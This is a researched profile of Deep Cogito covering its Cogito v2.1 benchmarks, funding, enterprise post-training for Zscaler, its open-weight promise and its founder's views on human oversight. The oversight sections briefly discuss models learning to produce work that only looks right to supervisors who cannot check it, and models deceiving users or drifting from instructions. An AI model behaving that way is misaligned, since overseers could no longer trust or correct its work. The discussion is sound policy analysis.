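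By late 2026 it had become difficult to compare Cogito v2.1 directly with newer models. On its page for *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning)*, Artificial Analysis gives no score on the current version of its main index and reports that no company offers public access to the model through an API, the usual way for software to send it questions. Anyone with enough hardware can still download and run it.

The scores that do overlap suggest that Cogito has fallen well behind. Artificial Analysis measured it at 17% on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model completes difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer. Solar Open 2, an open-weight model from July 2026 with well under half as many parameters, scored 28.3%, according to *Solar Open2 250B*. The newer model also fixed 70.4% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 42% for Cogito. That gap may overstate the difference, because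 Deep Cogito used a simple setup that allowed one attempt without running tests.

Model size had also become a poorer guide to performance. In August 2026, Willison reported that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had come within one point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion, on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's base model was by then about two generations newer than the one Deep Cogito had used. American companies were also releasing new open-weight models, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed in November. One of these companies probably now holds the title that Deep Cogito claimed a year earlier.

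## Models for companies, and Arora's views on oversight and openness

Deep Cogito sells access to a platform that businesses use to develop their own AI models from internal data, SiliconANGLE reported on 26 August 2026. Its income therefore does not depend on having the best open model. Also on 26 August, the company announced it had raised another $43 million, which it plans to spend on the enterprise business, a larger research team and new open models.

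TQ Ventures led the Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment after the seed round. Benchmark and South Park Commons invested again, and Nexus Venture Partners, Atreides Management and the cybersecurity company Zscaler joined them. Deep Cogito has now raised more than $56 million in all.

Other companies working on self-improving AI have raised much more. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May 2026, about 15 times as much as Deep Cogito's Series A, from a group that included Nvidia. Ineffable Intelligence closed a $1.1 billion round in April. Deep Cogito can manage with less because it builds on models that other companies have paid to pre-train. But in July 2025 it set out a two-step plan for superintelligence, which was to find a training recipe that keeps improving a model and then apply far more computing power to it. The second step will be difficult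 on its current budget.

### A model trained for one company

Zscaler was a customer before it became an investor. According to Agarwal, it wanted its own products, metrics and outcomes trained into the model's parameters, rather than a leading general model with a thin layer of customization.

The usual way to adapt a general model is to write instructions for it and let it look up company documents as it answers. Post-training instead changes the model itself. For example, if an employee appears to log in from two countries within an hour, a general model will probably call this suspicious. But the company's security team may have investigated 300 such alerts and found that nearly all came from staff using a VPN, which hides their location. Each old alert can become a training task, with the model's answer scored against what the investigators found. After enough of these tasks, the model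 should be better at picking out the few alerts that matter at that company.

When Zscaler (2026) announced in June that Deep Cogito was joining its Project AI-Guardian, a programme for securing companies' use of AI, Arora said that defending against the most advanced threats requires "specialized intelligence models, post-trained on a security team's data and outcomes". Agarwal makes the commercial argument for such models. He thinks pre-trained models have become a commodity, since several companies give away models of similar ability, and that nearly all the post-trained versions leave much of that ability unused. If he is right, the value lies in the customer's data and the skill to train on it.

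Some evidence for this comes from Cognition, an American company that makes AI coding tools. It post-trained Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for programming. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the resulting model scored 50.0% on a coding test run by Cognition, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3 and 50.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and cost 64% less to use than Fable. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3% and Fable scored 55.8%. Specialised training can therefore bring an open model level with a leading one on some work while leaving it far behind on closely related work. Customers would have to test the model on their own tasks to know which to expect.

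Zscaler is also keeping general models. OpenAI is a partner in the same programme, and Zscaler plans to build GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, into its products. Zscaler's June announcement includes no test results for the model Deep Cogito trained. Its decision to buy from Deep Cogito and then invest in it is a good sign, but Zscaler now has a financial interest in Deep Cogito's success, so its praise is weaker evidence than an unconnected customer's would be.

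The market has moved in Arora's direction. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* lists several companies that have recently released models post-trained on their own data and expertise, including the legal AI company Harvey and the insurer Travelers. Forrester attributes this to better open-weight models and easier-to-use post-training tools. At the start of December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, which businesses can run on their own infrastructure, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Agarwal writes that Arora was two years early on open models and for about eighteen months appeared to be wrong.

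Deep Cogito could be right about the market and still win only a small share of it. Thomson Reuters, another company on Forrester's list, developed its own models for about $40 million, nearly as much as Deep Cogito raised in its Series A. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report*, and most of the $40 million paid for research and engineering that the company can reuse. A specialist supplier could spread such spending over many customers, which is a good argument for hiring one. But the customers with the most valuable data are often large enough to do the work themselves.

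### From superintelligence to post-training

In April 2025, Deep Cogito announced that it was "building general superintelligence" and hoped to uncover abilities that people had not yet imagined. In July, it called superintelligence "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem", meaning that researchers can solve it with enough of a familiar kind of work. By August 2026, the South Park Commons page on the company had the heading "Post-training research lab", and Agarwal's essay below it did not mention superintelligence.

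The newer words, which look like a retreat, are on an investor's site. In June 2026, Deep Cogito was still introducing itself on Hugging Face, where it publishes its models, with the 2025 sentence about general superintelligence. The South Park Commons page also lists "recursive self-improvement" as a focus of the company's work. This is the idea that an AI system improves itself and the better version then does the same. Deep Cogito said in 2025 that it would reach superintelligence this way.

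Deep Cogito has probably changed its pitch but not its aim. A security company looking for a model has little use for a promise of superintelligence, while "post-training" describes what it would be paying for. The commercial work could help the research, because customers bring real tasks with known outcomes, and reliable ways to score a model's answers are hard to find outside mathematics and programming. It could equally take up most of a small team's time.

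### The promise to open every model

Deep Cogito wrote in July 2025 that "All models we create will be open sourced." VentureBeat reported the same commitment for future versions, but called the v2 models "open-ish" because some came with restrictive licences.

Read literally, the promise conflicts with what the company now sells. A model trained on a security team's past investigations may reveal which attacks succeeded and what the team tends to miss, so no sensible customer would let Deep Cogito publish it.

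A narrower reading makes the two compatible. In both 2025 posts, the promise comes just after plans for the next Cogito models, so "all models" can reasonably mean all the general models Deep Cogito develops for itself. Customising a model for a customer would be separate, private work, much as a company can publish its software freely and still charge for adapting it to one client. Income from this work could even pay for the open models. On this reading, Deep Cogito would break its promise only if it kept a better general model in-house and customised it for paying clients.

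That makes the pace of open releases important, and it has slowed since 2025, when there were three. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that smaller editions of v2.1 were planned, but nine months later SiliconANGLE still named the original 671-billion-parameter version as the newest Cogito model. No newer model appears to have come out by early December 2026. The company may be working on something that takes longer, and in August it renewed its plan for open models.

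"Open source" also overstates what Deep Cogito has released, and "open-weight" is more accurate. Anyone can download v2.1 and use it under the permissive MIT licence. But the European Open Source AI Index found no post-training data and no paper, and the company's public code repository for the models contained no training code.

### What Arora thinks about human oversight

Arora has said little in public about the safety of advanced AI. The press quotes him mostly on how the Cogito models perform and how the company trains them. He comes closest to the subject in VentureBeat's April 2025 report, where he presents IDA as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.

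Deep Cogito argues in an April 2025 post that current training limits a model to the ability of whoever oversees it. The company reasons that small models inherit the limits of the larger models they learn from, and that the largest models are limited by human ability because people select their training data. It treats this as an obstacle to building more capable models and offers IDA as a way past it. In its July post, the company says in parentheses that developers will need techniques to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans", but doesn't identify them.

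Agarwal gives the fullest account of Arora's views on oversight and openness, paraphrasing rather than quoting him. By this account, Arora thinks human oversight will soon be insufficient. He expects that once models are clearly smarter than their supervisors, alignment methods that rely on human judgment will begin to generalise in ways that nobody can inspect. The account concludes that it matters a great deal whether the leading models are open to inspection and where companies build them. Agarwal does not mark where Arora's argument ends, so the last point may be Agarwal's own.

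Specialists also take the worry about oversight seriously. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed it in a June 2026 podcast interview. Reed (2026) summarises his view that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will survive the move from human-level to superhuman systems. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, all the evidence so far comes from models still below human level in important respects, and he expects a significant change when models become better than their supervisors. For example, if two engineers compare long programs and neither can spot a hidden flaw, their preferences will teach the model to write programs that look right.

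Openness solves only part of this problem. Researchers anywhere can test an open-weight model, study what happens inside the network and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, without asking the company. They may find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. But if people cannot judge the work of a system smarter than they are, letting more people examine it does not solve that problem. Version 2.1 has 671 billion parameters, and nobody can read a model's intentions directly from them.

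The best reply is that researchers do not have to judge every answer if they can learn how a given kind of training shapes a model, and open models are useful for that research. Deep Cogito's own releases are less useful than they could be, because the company has not published the data, the code or the method for scoring steps of reasoning that researchers would want when studying how its training generalises.

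### IDA as an alignment strategy

Deep Cogito's *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*, the page that accompanies one of the first models, calls IDA an "alignment strategy for superintelligence". AI companies often use "alignment" for any post-training that makes a model more helpful, and Agarwal uses it this way when he writes that better alignment would make Llama 3 as good as GPT-4. In that sense, good test scores are evidence of alignment. For a superintelligent system, alignment also has to mean that the system keeps doing what people want when they can no longer check its work, and a high score in mathematics is not evidence of that.

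Deep Cogito has published no results on the second kind of alignment. Its posts for v1, v2 and v2.1 report the length of the models' reasoning and scores for knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. They include no tests of whether a model deceives users, helps with dangerous requests or drifts from its instructions as the training loop repeats. The page for the 14-billion-parameter v1 model has no such tests either, and the European index describes the v2.1 page as mostly usage information. The company may have run such tests privately.

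The gap matters more because Deep Cogito started v1 and v2.1 from base models, which normally have little or no training in refusing harmful requests. Any caution in the finished models therefore comes largely from Deep Cogito's own post-training. Other developers in a similar position have tested for safety. Thomson Reuters carried out adversarial studies, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers open models meant only for classifying content, but OpenAI still tested how safely they behaved in conversation because anyone who downloaded them could use them that way.

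Tests before release are especially important for open weights because a company cannot recall them. If someone finds a serious fault in a closed model, its owner can change it or switch it off, but copies of an open model stay in use, and their users can train away its safeguards. Unsloth, a company that repackages models to run on less hardware, distributes its own version of Cogito v2.1. People downloaded it 3,831 times in one month, and Deep Cogito cannot withdraw those copies.

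Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Researchers can study the effect by comparing EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a baseline model trained on unfiltered data, with 17 companion models that had filtered data or other safety measures. While Deep Cogito relies on other companies' base models, it cannot filter their pre-training data, but it could choose a base model trained on filtered data.

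The models Deep Cogito has released so far probably added little danger, since the DeepSeek model underneath v2.1 was already free to download. The superintelligence it says it is working towards is a harder case. Its July 2025 promise to open every model comes directly after its plan to build superintelligence, and makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Cognition was more cautious with a much less ambitious system. Its *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) cites cyber risks and announces a programme to share the coding model's weights securely with industry partners and researchers. A similar arrangement would give Arora some of the outside inspection he reportedly wants, but Deep Cogito would choose the inspectors.
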